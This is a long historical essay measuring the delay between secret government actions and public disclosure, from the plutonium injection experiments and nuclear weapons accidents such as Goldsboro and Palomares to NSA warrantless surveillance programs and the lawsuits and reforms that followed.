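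A specialist could therefore read about the experiments in a library, but the articles did not give names, and a patient who didn't know she had been in an experiment had no reason to look for its results. Around 1950, officials also told researchers to keep some unclassified information from the press. The AEC denied that it experimented on people, even as its isotopes office advertised the success of such research. In 1955 Hempelmann, by then a professor at Rochester, suggested that researchers pose as life insurance agents so they could examine AEC workers without saying why. He remarked that it was easier to find an excuse with hospital patients.

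None of these methods depended on classifying documents, so stricter limits on classification would not have stopped them. A rule requiring doctors to tell patients the truth would have done more for the people described in the journals.

### Counting the years

| | Plutonium injections | Green Run |
|---|---|---|
| The harm begins | April 10, 1945 | December 2, 1949 |
| Someone inside knows | The same day | The same day |
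| The public learns its substance | Between 1971 and October 1986 | 1986, or soon after |
| The government confirms it or releases the record | 1971 | February 1986 |
| **Public lag** | 26 to 41 years | about 36 years |
| **Official lag** | about 26 years | about 36 years |

It is uncertain when the public learned of the injections. The Advisory Committee says only that patients, families and the public lacked information "until the 1970s", which suggests a date in that decade. The latest reasonable date is 1986, when the House report appeared. Counting the 1962 article as disclosure would cut the public lag to 17 years, but its readers would have thought all the patients were dying. Some relatives waited longest, first hearing of the injections from Welsome's series, which appeared 48 years after the first injection.

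The official lag may also be understated. In 1971 the government made a technical report available on request but did not publicize it. By a stricter standard, the government arguably confirmed the experiments only in December 1993, a lag of more than 48 years.

### What the delay cost

The doctors in 1945 thought any cancers would appear within ten or twenty years, so the patients most needed checkups between about 1955 and 1967. Even the shortest official delay lasted beyond that period. The patient who lived until 1984 died before the House report came out. If he had been told, doctors who knew about the plutonium in his bones could have cared for him for almost four decades.

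It is unclear whether better care would have changed anything. The Advisory Committee could not determine whether the plutonium had physically harmed any individual patient, though at least two survivors and one exhumed body had bone changes of unclear significance. In a 1970s study, researchers calculated that six patients had received doses high enough to cause bone tumors, but they found no tumors. The lost care may have mattered less than the lost chance to refuse the plutonium, or at least to know about it. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) reports that the Committee thought the radiation had probably done less damage than "the initial secrecy" and the later dishonesty. This is a judgment rather than a finding, because damage to trust can't be measured on the same scale as a tumor, but it fits the testimony of the many witnesses who told the Committee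 that the government had kept its secrets from Americans rather than from the enemy.

Evidence also disappeared. Much of what is known about consent comes from the AEC's 1974 interviews with the people who ran the experiments. If the AEC had waited until 1994, fewer of them would have been alive. Records of other programs are thinner or gone. In 1993 the government knew of 13 secret radiation releases into the environment, and later searches found many more. The San Francisco Public Press has described a Navy plan to inject San Francisco 49ers football players with radioactive chromium. Four decades later, a scientist recalled watching the team being examined, but no report has surfaced to show whether the study went ahead.

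The AEC feared lawsuits in 1947, and secrecy delayed them for about half a century. The government eventually paid $4.8 million over 12 of the 18 plutonium patients, or $400,000 for each, according to A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado.

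## Nuclear weapons accidents and false alarms

When a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, newspapers reported the crash at once and mentioned the bombs. Unlike the plutonium patients, readers knew that something had happened, but they did not learn how close one of the bombs had come to exploding. Because the public can hear of an accident long before it hears how dangerous the accident was, the lag for each should be measured separately. In most of these cases the harm to the public was a risk rather than an injury, and it began on the day people were exposed to that risk.

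### The crash at Goldsboro

The B-52 was on airborne alert, a program that kept armed bombers in the air for a possible strike on the Soviet Union. On January 24 its right wing failed and the plane broke apart. Five of the eight crew members survived. One bomb came down by parachute with little damage. The other broke up in waterlogged farmland, where the Air Force dug 50 feet down but did not find one part, which contained uranium. It then bought an easement that bars digging there without permission. Each bomb had a yield of about four megatons, roughly 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

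*Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina* reports that the Greensboro Record ran the headline "Jet Carrying A-Weapons Crashes". The Air Force said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion.

Engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, reported on the two bombs in February. They found that the breakup of the plane had started the arming sequence, which normally requires a person to act. On the bomb with the parachute, the sequence ran almost to the end. The National Security Archive, which posted fuller versions of two of the reports in 2022, says both attributed the bomb's failure to detonate to one switch that was still set to "safe".

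The Air Force officials who reassured the public may have believed what they said, since nobody had yet studied the bombs closely. By the end of February the government had learned that these assurances were wrong, but it kept the finding secret. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told a private meeting of State and Defense officials that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. He mentioned a crash in Texas in the same remark.

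Part of the story became public anyway. Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, wrote in a book that a single switch had prevented the detonation. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, checked Lapp's account in a secret memo. He corrected several errors but agreed that one simple switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) reports that Jones also concluded the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo through a FOIA request while researching his book *Command and Control*, and the Guardian published it in September 2013.

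The UNC Libraries blog post *Is anyone else surprised at the wide attention being given this account* objected that little of this was new, and pointed to an article on the library's own site from five years earlier. Most of the basic story was already public, but before 2013 readers had no good way to choose between an outside physicist's account and the Air Force's reassurance, and the outside accounts contained mistakes. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), which repeated Lapp's claim, gave each bomb a yield of 24 megatons, six times too high. The library's earlier article apparently named the wrong bomb as the one that nearly exploded. Jones's memo showed that the government's own safety expert had accepted Lapp's central claim.

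### Whether one switch was enough

People still disagree about how close the Goldsboro bomb came to detonating. In *The final switch*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) describes skeptics who argued that such bombs are very hard to set off by accident. He answers that they are thinking of accidents such as a fire or a hard landing, which might set off some of a bomb's explosives unevenly, whereas at Goldsboro the bomb's normal firing sequence was under way.

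What the last switch shows is harder to judge. According to an internal Sandia film, which Schlosser obtained and Wellerstein quotes, some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", and others could say that every switch but one had operated. Designers include several safety devices because some may fail, so a defender can fairly call the outcome a success.

The last device was not very reliable. According to the film, the same type of switch had operated by mistake in about 30 other incidents. On the second Goldsboro bomb, the impact turned the switch to its armed setting but also damaged it, and that bomb was not close to detonating. We can't calculate a probability from the 30 failures without knowing how many such switches were in service and for how long. But the failures do show that luck played a part, and it seems reasonable to call the accident a near miss.

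Accounts also differ on how many devices failed, though they agree that all but one did. The Independent's *Revealed* cites Jones's finding that three of four did not operate properly, while Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official, said five of six failed.

Sandia finished its reports too late for anyone at Goldsboro to use them to avoid the danger. Airborne alert flights continued for seven more years, however, and people living under their routes could, at least in principle, have used the reports to ask the government to stop flying the bombs overhead.

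### The bomb in the Pacific

On December 5, 1965, a Navy attack jet carrying a one-megaton hydrogen bomb rolled off an elevator on the aircraft carrier USS Ticonderoga and sank in about 16,000 feet of water. Ships searched for the pilot for about two hours before giving up. The carrier was on its way from duty off Vietnam to the Japanese port of Yokosuka, although Japan did not allow nuclear weapons in its ports.

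The Pentagon kept the 1965 loss of a hydrogen bomb off Okinawa secret until 1981, when it said in a few lines that the accident had happened "more than 500 miles from land". It did not name the ship, the Ticonderoga. In May 1989 William Arkin, of the Institute for Policy Studies, and Joshua Handler, of Greenpeace, released pages from the ship's log. These show that the accident happened about 200 miles east of Okinawa and 70 miles from the closest island, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-Bomb Lost at Sea in '65 Off Okinawa, U.S. Admits*.

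Pentagon spokesman Dan Howard said the bomb was 80 miles from the nearest land. According to the Deseret News' *1965 N-bomb on Pacific floor poses no danger, U.S. says*, he told reporters that a State Department document had later changed the 1981 wording to 500 miles "from the Asian mainland". He said that the report "was not complete" but there had been no cover-up, and that the bomb was no threat to anyone.

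Howard may have been right about the danger, since the bomb lay more than three miles down. But "500 miles from land" was false, as anyone with the ship's log could have seen. According to Arkin, the Navy wanted to hide the presence of nuclear weapons aboard ships that called at Japanese ports. The facts fit this explanation but don't prove it. The two researchers found the log in the National Archives, which keeps the Navy's sailing logs. One of the best records of the accident was therefore in a public archive while the Pentagon's official account was still wrong.

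### What the Pentagon counted

The loss from the Ticonderoga was one of 32 accidents on the Pentagon's 1981 list. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013), the Pentagon drew up the list after a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980, killing one airman, and some of the accidents on it had never been public before. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014), whose title uses the military's term for serious nuclear weapons accidents, traces the official count from 17 on the first list, in 1968, to 27 by 1977.

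The Pentagon explained in the introduction to its list of nuclear weapons accidents why some had stayed secret. The location of a nuclear weapon is classified, so officials normally neither confirm nor deny that one is present. After an accident, they might or might not disclose the weapon's presence, "depending upon the possibility of public hazard or alarm". The officials who made this decision also had to defend the weapons program.

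Definitions account for some of the difference between the counts. The Pentagon's definition covered fires, explosions of a weapon's conventional explosive, contamination, losses, thefts and hazards to the public, whether "actual or implied". The Pentagon removed from its list a 1966 case in which a warhead fell about eight feet aboard a Navy ship and was dented, and reclassified it as a "significant incident", which is defensible. But according to Maggelet and Oskins, the list also omits four failed missile launches at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. The Pentagon had told the press about at least two of them at the time, so secrecy can't explain why those two are missing.

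One entry, for the spring of 1968, gives the location only as the Atlantic and lists the other details as still classified. The Center for Defense Information, a group critical of Pentagon policy, thought the accident was probably the sinking of the submarine USS Scorpion with 99 men aboard. The Goldsboro entry describes the missing uranium and the easement and includes the statement "No explosion occurred", but it doesn't mention the switch.

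A Sandia study found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968, according to Schlosser in Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013). That is about 66 weapons a year, while the Pentagon's list averages about one accident a year. These rates aren't directly comparable, because one accident can involve several weapons and many of Sandia's incidents were probably minor. Still, an engineer looking for weak points in a weapon would learn far more from 1,200 cases than from the 32 on the Pentagon's list. Arkin and Handler also counted more than 1,200 accidents, but theirs were at sea and included nuclear-powered ships. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser said that the Pentagon's list contains inaccuracies and omits key events.

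### Palomares and Thule

On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker above Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast. Seven of the 11 airmen died. The conventional explosives in two of the four hydrogen bombs went off when the bombs hit the ground, scattering plutonium over the fields. A third bomb landed nearly intact, and the fourth fell into the Mediterranean, where the Navy searched for it for about 80 days with 33 ships and 3,000 people. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and plants to the United States.

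The government could hardly hide this, but it tried to avoid the word "nuclear", partly because the Spanish government had asked it to. Air Force press officers told reporters that they still had not found "the thing that is not a bomb", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

On January 21, 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. One crew member died, and the bombs broke up and spread radioactive debris. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which banned nuclear weapons from its territory. Large crowds protested in Danish cities, and the Danish government complained to Washington.

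Within days of the Thule crash, McNamara ordered nuclear weapons off the planes on airborne alert, and the program ended that year. The Pentagon's own list gives three reasons: the accidents, "particularly those at Palomares and Thule", the rising cost, and new missiles that could survive an attack. The public had also known about the crash at Goldsboro, but not that a bomb had nearly exploded there, and the flights went on. Publicity alone didn't stop the flights, which continued for two years after Palomares. Thule differed in that an ally's voters were angry and the military needed the bombers less.

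### Two false alarms

On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because test data had got into the live warning system. Fighter planes took off before officers established that no missiles were coming. The press reported the alarm within days, and the Pentagon acknowledged it. Too many people at different bases had probably seen the alert for officials to keep it quiet.

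The 1983 scare was much harder to see from outside. No alarm sounded in the United States. The danger, if there was one, was that Soviet leaders might mistake the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 for preparations for a real attack. For years some writers argued that the exercise was too routine to have frightened anyone. In 2013 the National Security Archive published newly declassified chronologies showing at least four new elements in the exercise.

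The most important evidence, according to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, was the 109-page "War Scare" report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board from 1990. The government released the report in October 2015. The CIA and the National Security Agency had already described the scare in their own histories, but in much less depth.

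Its release did not settle the argument over how dangerous the 1983 war scare was. A note in the State Department's official history, posted by the National Security Archive, says that intelligence agencies and policymakers reacted quite differently to the scare and that their views changed over time. Some intelligence reports from the period concluded that Moscow did not expect a military confrontation soon. Engineers could take the Goldsboro bomb apart and see which switch had held, but the danger in 1983 depended on what Soviet leaders believed, which American files can't fully show.

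### The event and the danger

| Case | Harm begins | Insiders know | Public learns | Government confirms | Public lag | Official lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro: the crash | January 24, 1961 | Same day | Within days | Within days | Days | Days |
| Goldsboro: the near miss | January 24, 1961 | February 1961 | By 1969 | By September 2013 | Under 9 years | Up to about 53 years |
| Ticonderoga: the loss | December 5, 1965 | Same day | 1981 | 1981 | About 15 years | About 15 years |
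| Ticonderoga: the location | December 5, 1965 | Same day | May 1989 | May 1989 | About 23 years | About 23 years |
| Palomares | January 17, 1966 | Same day | Within days | Within weeks | Days | Weeks |
| Thule | January 21, 1968 | Same day | Within days | Within days | Days | Days |
| NORAD false alarm | November 9, 1979 | Same day | Within days | Within days | Days | Days |
| 1983 war scare: the danger | November 1983 | 1983–84, in conflicting reports | By 2004, as a dispute | October 2015 | Up to 21 years | About 32 years |

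The public lag for the near miss at Goldsboro depends on whether Lapp's book counts as disclosure. The table counts it because Lapp had the substance right, although proof did not become public until 2013. The official lag is a maximum because the National Security Archive had posted the notes of McNamara's private remark at some earlier date.

### Safety fixes

There is evidence that secrecy kept accident reports from engineers and hid the weapons' faults from outsiders who might have demanded repairs. Either could have delayed safer weapons.

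In 1958 President Eisenhower and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs gave the British prime minister an optimistic account of weapons safety. Neither knew that the military was introducing weapons with the nuclear material permanently inside, which made accidents more dangerous. Later that year a briefing officer told Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental detonation "approaches zero". When Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia, studied the problem for a 1959 report, the armed services were reluctant to give him their accident data. He recommended that the Pentagon pass reports of every accident to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons laboratories. In the same report he warned that an accidental explosion might set off "public and diplomatic reactions" that would cripple military readiness. People in the program therefore had a reason to fear publicity as well as the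 accident itself.

Secrecy did not stop every repair. After Goldsboro, engineers recommended speeding up a modification already under way. The accidents at Palomares and Thule then led to a new standard that the chance of an accidental detonation anywhere in an arsenal of 10,000 or more weapons should be no higher than one in a million a year.

In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, wrote that seven types of older air-delivered weapon should be retired or modified. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions", according to a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official. To make their case, Sandia's staff showed officials a board of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing. Stevens wrote that some officials saw this as an attack on how they managed the stockpile and were so angry that their comments "defied reason".

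Further studies found that four weapons needed "time urgent" attention. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, five years after Fowler's letter. The changes helped, but a Sandia review published in 1987 still listed the same four as a concern.

Secrecy was only one cause of this delay, and perhaps not the main one. The officials who stalled had clearances and had heard the engineers' case, but they had reasons to hesitate. General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers, wrote in 1959 of finding "a point of balance" between safety and a quick, reliable response. In the 1970s the experts could not calculate how unsafe any weapon was, and senior officials reasoned that they had time for more study because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. A public budget fight might also have taken years.

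Secrecy protected officials from anyone who could overrule them. The clearest example is a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. During the 1980s, senior officials at the Pentagon and the Energy Department dodged questions about the safety of its warhead, and engineers inside the weapons program could not get the missile taken off alert. Then Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the laboratories testified to Congress, and the Washington Post reported the problem. By the end of 1990 Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, had permanently banned the missile from alert bombers in peacetime, a decision made easier by the approaching end of the Cold War.

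There is a good argument for keeping some of this secret. Stevens himself wanted fewer people to have the weapons manuals because he thought they could teach a saboteur too much. But Congress and the public needed to know that the government's own engineers wanted certain weapons fixed or taken off the planes and that officials were delaying, and they could have been told this without seeing the manuals.

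Stevens finished his history in 2001 and tried to keep it at a low classification level so that many weapons specialists could read it. Sandia distributed it at a higher one, and when he prepared a shorter version, the Energy Department classified that too. The National Security Archive requested the history in March 2014 and published it in November 2022, with much of the section on Goldsboro still blacked out.

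## Warrantless surveillance by the NSA

People usually don't notice when an intelligence agency copies their telegrams or phone records, so they can't object, sue or request the right file until someone tells them about it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took part in three programs that collected Americans' messages, or records of them, without individual warrants. Some officials, judges and members of Congress knew of these programs for years before the public did.

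### Telegrams, 1945 to 1975

During World War II, military censors could see every international telegram, and they passed copies of foreign ones to military intelligence. In August 1945, with the war ending, two Army representatives went to New York to ask the three main telegraph companies to keep supplying copies. An official at ITT refused. Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the arrangement illegal. The representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it wouldn't want to be the only company that didn't cooperate. ITT gave in, and RCA soon joined.

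The companies' lawyers had all advised against the copying, and the executives wanted the Attorney General to promise them protection. According to *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, from the Church Committee's Senate investigation, the records don't show that he did so in 1945. The copying began within weeks anyway, under the code name SHAMROCK.

Officials knew they had a legal problem, because the Communications Act of 1934 barred telegraph employees from disclosing messages. In June 1948 the chairmen of the Senate and House Judiciary committees learned of the arrangement from officials who wanted the law changed. The Senate committee approved an amendment in a closed session, but the Defense Department didn't want senators to discuss it on the floor, and the bill went no further. To keep the arrangement secret, the department gave up its chance of clear legal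 authority. The public learned of the arrangement in 1975, 27 years after the two chairmen did.

The program also became more intrusive without anyone approving it again. At first, people sorted paper tapes by hand to find foreign governments' messages. When RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape in the 1960s, the NSA could search telegrams by computer for the names of Americans on its watch list. From 1967 that list included people active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. By the early 1970s analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies never asked how the NSA used their customers' messages, and the NSA never told them.

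*Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (Snider, 1999) describes how hard the program was to find, even for a Senate investigator. The NSA retirees Snider interviewed complained about parking spaces and knew nothing of spying on Americans. Then, in May 1975, the committee received a CIA list of the CIA's own possible abuses, which mentioned a New York office for copying telegrams. The NSA stalled for weeks before offering to brief only two senators. It agreed to brief Snider after newspapers printed parts of the story that summer.

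Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger had already ended the program on May 15. The NSA told the committee that the program was no longer a valuable source and that the risk of exposure had grown.

President Ford called members of the committee to ask them not to publish its findings. His attorney general, Edward Levi, argued in person that publication would damage national security, especially if the report named the companies. The committee voted to publish, largely on party lines, and Church read the report aloud on November 6, 1975. Snider knew of no other congressional committee that had voted to override a president in this way.

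Snider had recommended leaving out the companies' names because he thought exposing them would discourage others from helping. The committee's chief counsel replied that the companies had owed their customers privacy. People who believed the program had violated their rights sued the companies, but Snider later concluded that companies had kept cooperating, but with more lawyers involved and the agreements in writing. He was the CIA's inspector general by then, so he had seen these relationships firsthand. The help telephone companies gave the NSA after 2001 suggests he was right.

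In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a special court whose approval the government normally needs before it wiretaps someone inside the United States to gather intelligence. The court meets in secret and at first heard only from the government's lawyers. The NSA did not release the volume on the 1970s from its own history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1998), until July 2007.

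### The program of October 2001

After the September 11 attacks, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked NSA director Michael Hayden whether his agency could do more. Hayden said it couldn't under its existing authority, then listed what he could do with more authority. President Bush approved a new program in October 2001 and renewed it about every 45 days, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009).

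The NSA began intercepting, without a court order, international calls and emails in which it had a reasonable basis to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. It also collected bulk metadata, which shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Most of these records were about people with no connection to terrorism.

FISA seemed to forbid the interceptions. John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argued that the Constitution gave the President the power to order them in wartime and that Congress could not take that power away. After the interceptions became public, the department added that Congress had approved them in September 2001, when it authorized force against those responsible for the attacks. But FISA already had a wartime rule, which allowed surveillance without a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war.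 It is hard to believe that Congress meant to replace that limit with an open-ended exception without saying so.

Every renewal formally went through several checks. CIA analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, at first without knowing its purpose. Tenet's chief of staff then added a paragraph, originally supplied by a senior White House official, saying that terrorists could and would attack the United States again. If CIA lawyers found the case for renewal too weak, they asked for more threat information. No director ever declined to sign. The threat was real, but this procedure was unlikely to stop the program, because a weak case led only to a request for a stronger one.

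In 2003 and early 2004, new lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that they couldn't defend parts of the program. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care when the program came up for renewal in March, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify it. On March 10, 2004, White House counsel Alberto Gonzales and chief of staff Andrew Card went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Comey got there first, and Ashcroft refused to sign.

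Ashcroft had been certifying the program for more than two years. The blog emptywheel's *When and to What Degree Was John Ashcroft Read into the Illegal* (2009) quotes notes by FBI director Robert Mueller, which say Ashcroft complained from his bed that the program's secrecy rules had barred him from getting the legal advice he needed. Gonzales signed the renewal himself the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps* reports that Comey and Mueller threatened to resign because they believed the program was illegal.

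Bush then agreed to changes, including a halt to the bulk collection of internet metadata. The halt was brief, as Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the FISA court let the NSA resume under new restrictions in July 2004, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). Some years later, after serious breaches of the court's rules, the NSA ended the collection because it had found the records of limited value.

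Cleared officials had therefore forced a change within weeks, which outsiders could not have done, but they could not tell the public what the dispute was about. Comey described the hospital visit to the Senate in May 2007. People argued about the visit without knowing what it had been about until two years later, when the Offices of Inspectors General confirmed that the dispute concerned activities other than the interceptions Bush had acknowledged.

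Members of Congress were even less able to act. The White House began briefing a few of them on October 25, 2001. Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Hayden that month to express concern. Her letter stayed classified until January 2006, according to *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (Nancy Pelosi's office, 2009).

### The story the *New York Times* held

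James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the *New York Times* had a draft of the story before the November 2004 presidential election. The White House asked the paper not to print it. Bill Keller, the executive editor, later gave two main reasons for waiting. Officials had argued that publication would show terrorists how the government was catching them, and they had assured the paper that everyone involved was satisfied the program was legal.

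The first reason deserved weight, since editors can't easily test such a claim and a mistake could cost lives. The second was at best incomplete. Only months earlier, the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI had been ready to resign over part of the program. The department had since approved a revised version, so officials may have believed the assurance. But editors who had heard about the dispute might have decided differently.

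The *Times* kept reporting, learned more about officials' doubts, and published the story on December 16, 2005, leaving out some technical details. Bush confirmed the interceptions the next day. If the paper had published in late 2004, the delay before the public learned of the program would have been about three years instead of four, and voters would have known about it when they chose a president.

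The official history took much longer. In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the program. They interviewed about 200 people, but Ashcroft, Yoo, Card and Tenet declined or did not respond. Congress received the full report in July 2009, and the public got a short unclassified version. The legal opinions behind the program were still secret, and the National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) describes the Archive's lawsuit to obtain them.

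In April 2015, after the *Times* sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the government released a redacted copy of the full report. The inspectors general had found that secrecy made the program less effective and that intelligence officials struggled to name attacks it had stopped, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA*.

### Everyone's phone records

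The *Times* story of December 2005 did not mention the bulk collection of phone records, but it made the phone companies nervous about supplying them. Early in 2006, reporters at *USA Today* were looking into the collection. The government therefore decided to ask the FISA court for an order compelling the companies to cooperate.

The government planned to rely on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which lets the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations. Congress was then debating whether to renew or narrow that section, without any public discussion of the government's plan. The version that Bush signed in March 2006 required the records to be "relevant" to an investigation.

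In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA was collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans with the help of AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. Verizon and BellSouth denied it, the government confirmed nothing, and the newspaper later said it couldn't establish that those two companies had contracts with the NSA. The story was right about the collection, but readers had good reason to doubt it.

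On May 24, about two weeks after the article, Judge Malcolm Howard approved the collection in secret. He issued a ten-page order but no opinion explaining why the collection was legal. The government had argued that all the records were relevant because the NSA's analysis worked only if it had them in bulk. Its written argument did not discuss a privacy law that restricts what phone companies may give the government, and the government did not raise that law with the court until late 2008. An opposing lawyer would probably have raised it in 2006, but there was none. Medine (2014) told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* that no judge of the court wrote an opinion justifying the program until August 2013.

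NSA analysts could search the records only by starting with a number that they had reason to link to terrorism. They could then look at every number it had been in contact with, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those. If each phone had been in touch with 100 others, with no overlap, one search could reach

100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,100 phones

Stopping after two steps would have limited the total to 10,100. The NSA kept the records for five years, including records of people no search ever reached.

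Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, knew about the program because he sat on the Intelligence Committee. In May 2011, as Congress prepared to extend Section 215 again, he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the law. Senate rules barred him from revealing the interpretation. The Constitution would have protected him from prosecution for disclosing it in a Senate speech, but he would have risked his committee seat.

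In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, and added, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false but could not correct it in public. Clapper later apologized for the answer.

On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The order, signed by a judge, required a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records every day. Readers who had doubted *USA Today*'s 2006 report on the NSA's collection of call records now had documentary evidence, and the government confirmed the program within days.

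### Lawsuits without proof

In the United States, a person can sue over a government action only if it has injured her or is about to. This requirement, called standing, is very hard to meet when the government keeps its list of targets secret. In 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled that the warrantless interceptions were unconstitutional. An appeals court threw the case out the next year because none of the plaintiffs could show that the NSA had intercepted their own calls. An Islamic charity in Oregon had evidence in a classified document that the government had sent it by mistake. Another appeals court would not let the charity use the document because it was a state secret.

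In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court considered who could challenge a 2008 law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who regularly spoke with people the government was likely to watch. Some had paid for flights abroad rather than risk a phone call. The Court ruled against them five to four in February 2013, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that people can't create standing to sue by spending money to avoid a harm they only suspect.

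The majority worried that if a suspected terrorist could learn whether he was a target by filing a lawsuit, the surveillance would be useless. The dissenters thought interception was so likely that the plaintiffs should have been able to sue. The government had assured the justices that criminal defendants would be notified when prosecutors used evidence from this surveillance, and could then challenge it. But the Justice Department was not giving that notice in many cases, and changed its practice only later in 2013.

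Snowden's leak gave the next plaintiffs the proof they needed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a customer of the Verizon company named in the leaked order, sued within a week. That December, two trial judges disagreed about whether the phone program was lawful. In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the ACLU had standing and that Section 215 did not authorize bulk collection.

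Congress took two years to act. At the start of 2015, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board still listed its recommendation to end the program as "not implemented", according to Common Dreams (2015). That June, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection in November and left the records with the phone companies. It also let the FISA court hear from independent lawyers in important cases.

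### Three programs, four dates

| | SHAMROCK | Interceptions without court orders | Bulk phone records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm begins | August 1945 | October 2001 | Late 2001 |
| Someone inside knows | Same month | Same month | Same time |
| The public learns its substance | August to November 1975 | December 16, 2005 | May 2006, in a disputed account; June 5, 2013, with proof |
| The government confirms it or releases the record | November 6, 1975, through a Senate committee | December 17, 2005 | June 2013 |
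| **Public lag** | about 30 years | about 4 years | 4 to 12 years |
| **Official lag** | about 30 years | about 4 years | nearly 12 years |

The lag for phone records is about seven years if counted from the 2006 court order, when the program took its final legal form. SHAMROCK's official lag in the table would be longer if confirmation had to come from the executive branch, which refused to send witnesses when Church read his report.

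All of these delays were shorter than the 50 years some relatives of plutonium patients waited, but not because of the 25-year rule. The public learned of the 2001 interceptions and the phone records from people who broke the secrecy rules, and of SHAMROCK from a committee that defied a president.

### What disclosure cost

Government officials said that Snowden had done grave damage by showing terrorists and foreign governments how the United States gathers intelligence. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee added that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and concerned military and intelligence programs. This charge is serious, but it doesn't show that revealing the phone program did harm. The damage from each disclosure has to be judged separately, because a leaker can expose a program the public ought to know about along with many it doesn't need to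 know about.

The best evidence on the phone program comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members had access to classified files. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records mostly duplicated what the FBI already had or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

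If the program contributed so little, terrorists gained little by learning to avoid it. Officials in 2006 could not have been sure of that, but they had seven years to check, and a public debate might have made them check sooner. The board saw no evidence of bad faith or deliberate abuse. It worried mainly that the government could misuse such a large collection in the future and that people would stop making lawful but sensitive calls.

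The ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reports that two of the board's five members disagreed with its conclusions. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a safeguard may be worth having even if it hasn't yet stopped an attack. That is true of some safeguards, but this one kept a record of everyone's calls. In a second report, the board judged the surveillance at issue in *Clapper v. Amnesty* valuable, so exposing that program may have done more harm than exposing the phone records program.

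The board could have asked these questions years earlier, but it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012. Congress had made it an independent agency in 2007. Its chairman, David Medine, took office a week before the *Guardian* published the court order.

### Annual totals since 2014

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has published surveillance statistics every year since 2014, and a statute now requires it to do so. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025* came out in 2026, so the public now waits months for these totals.

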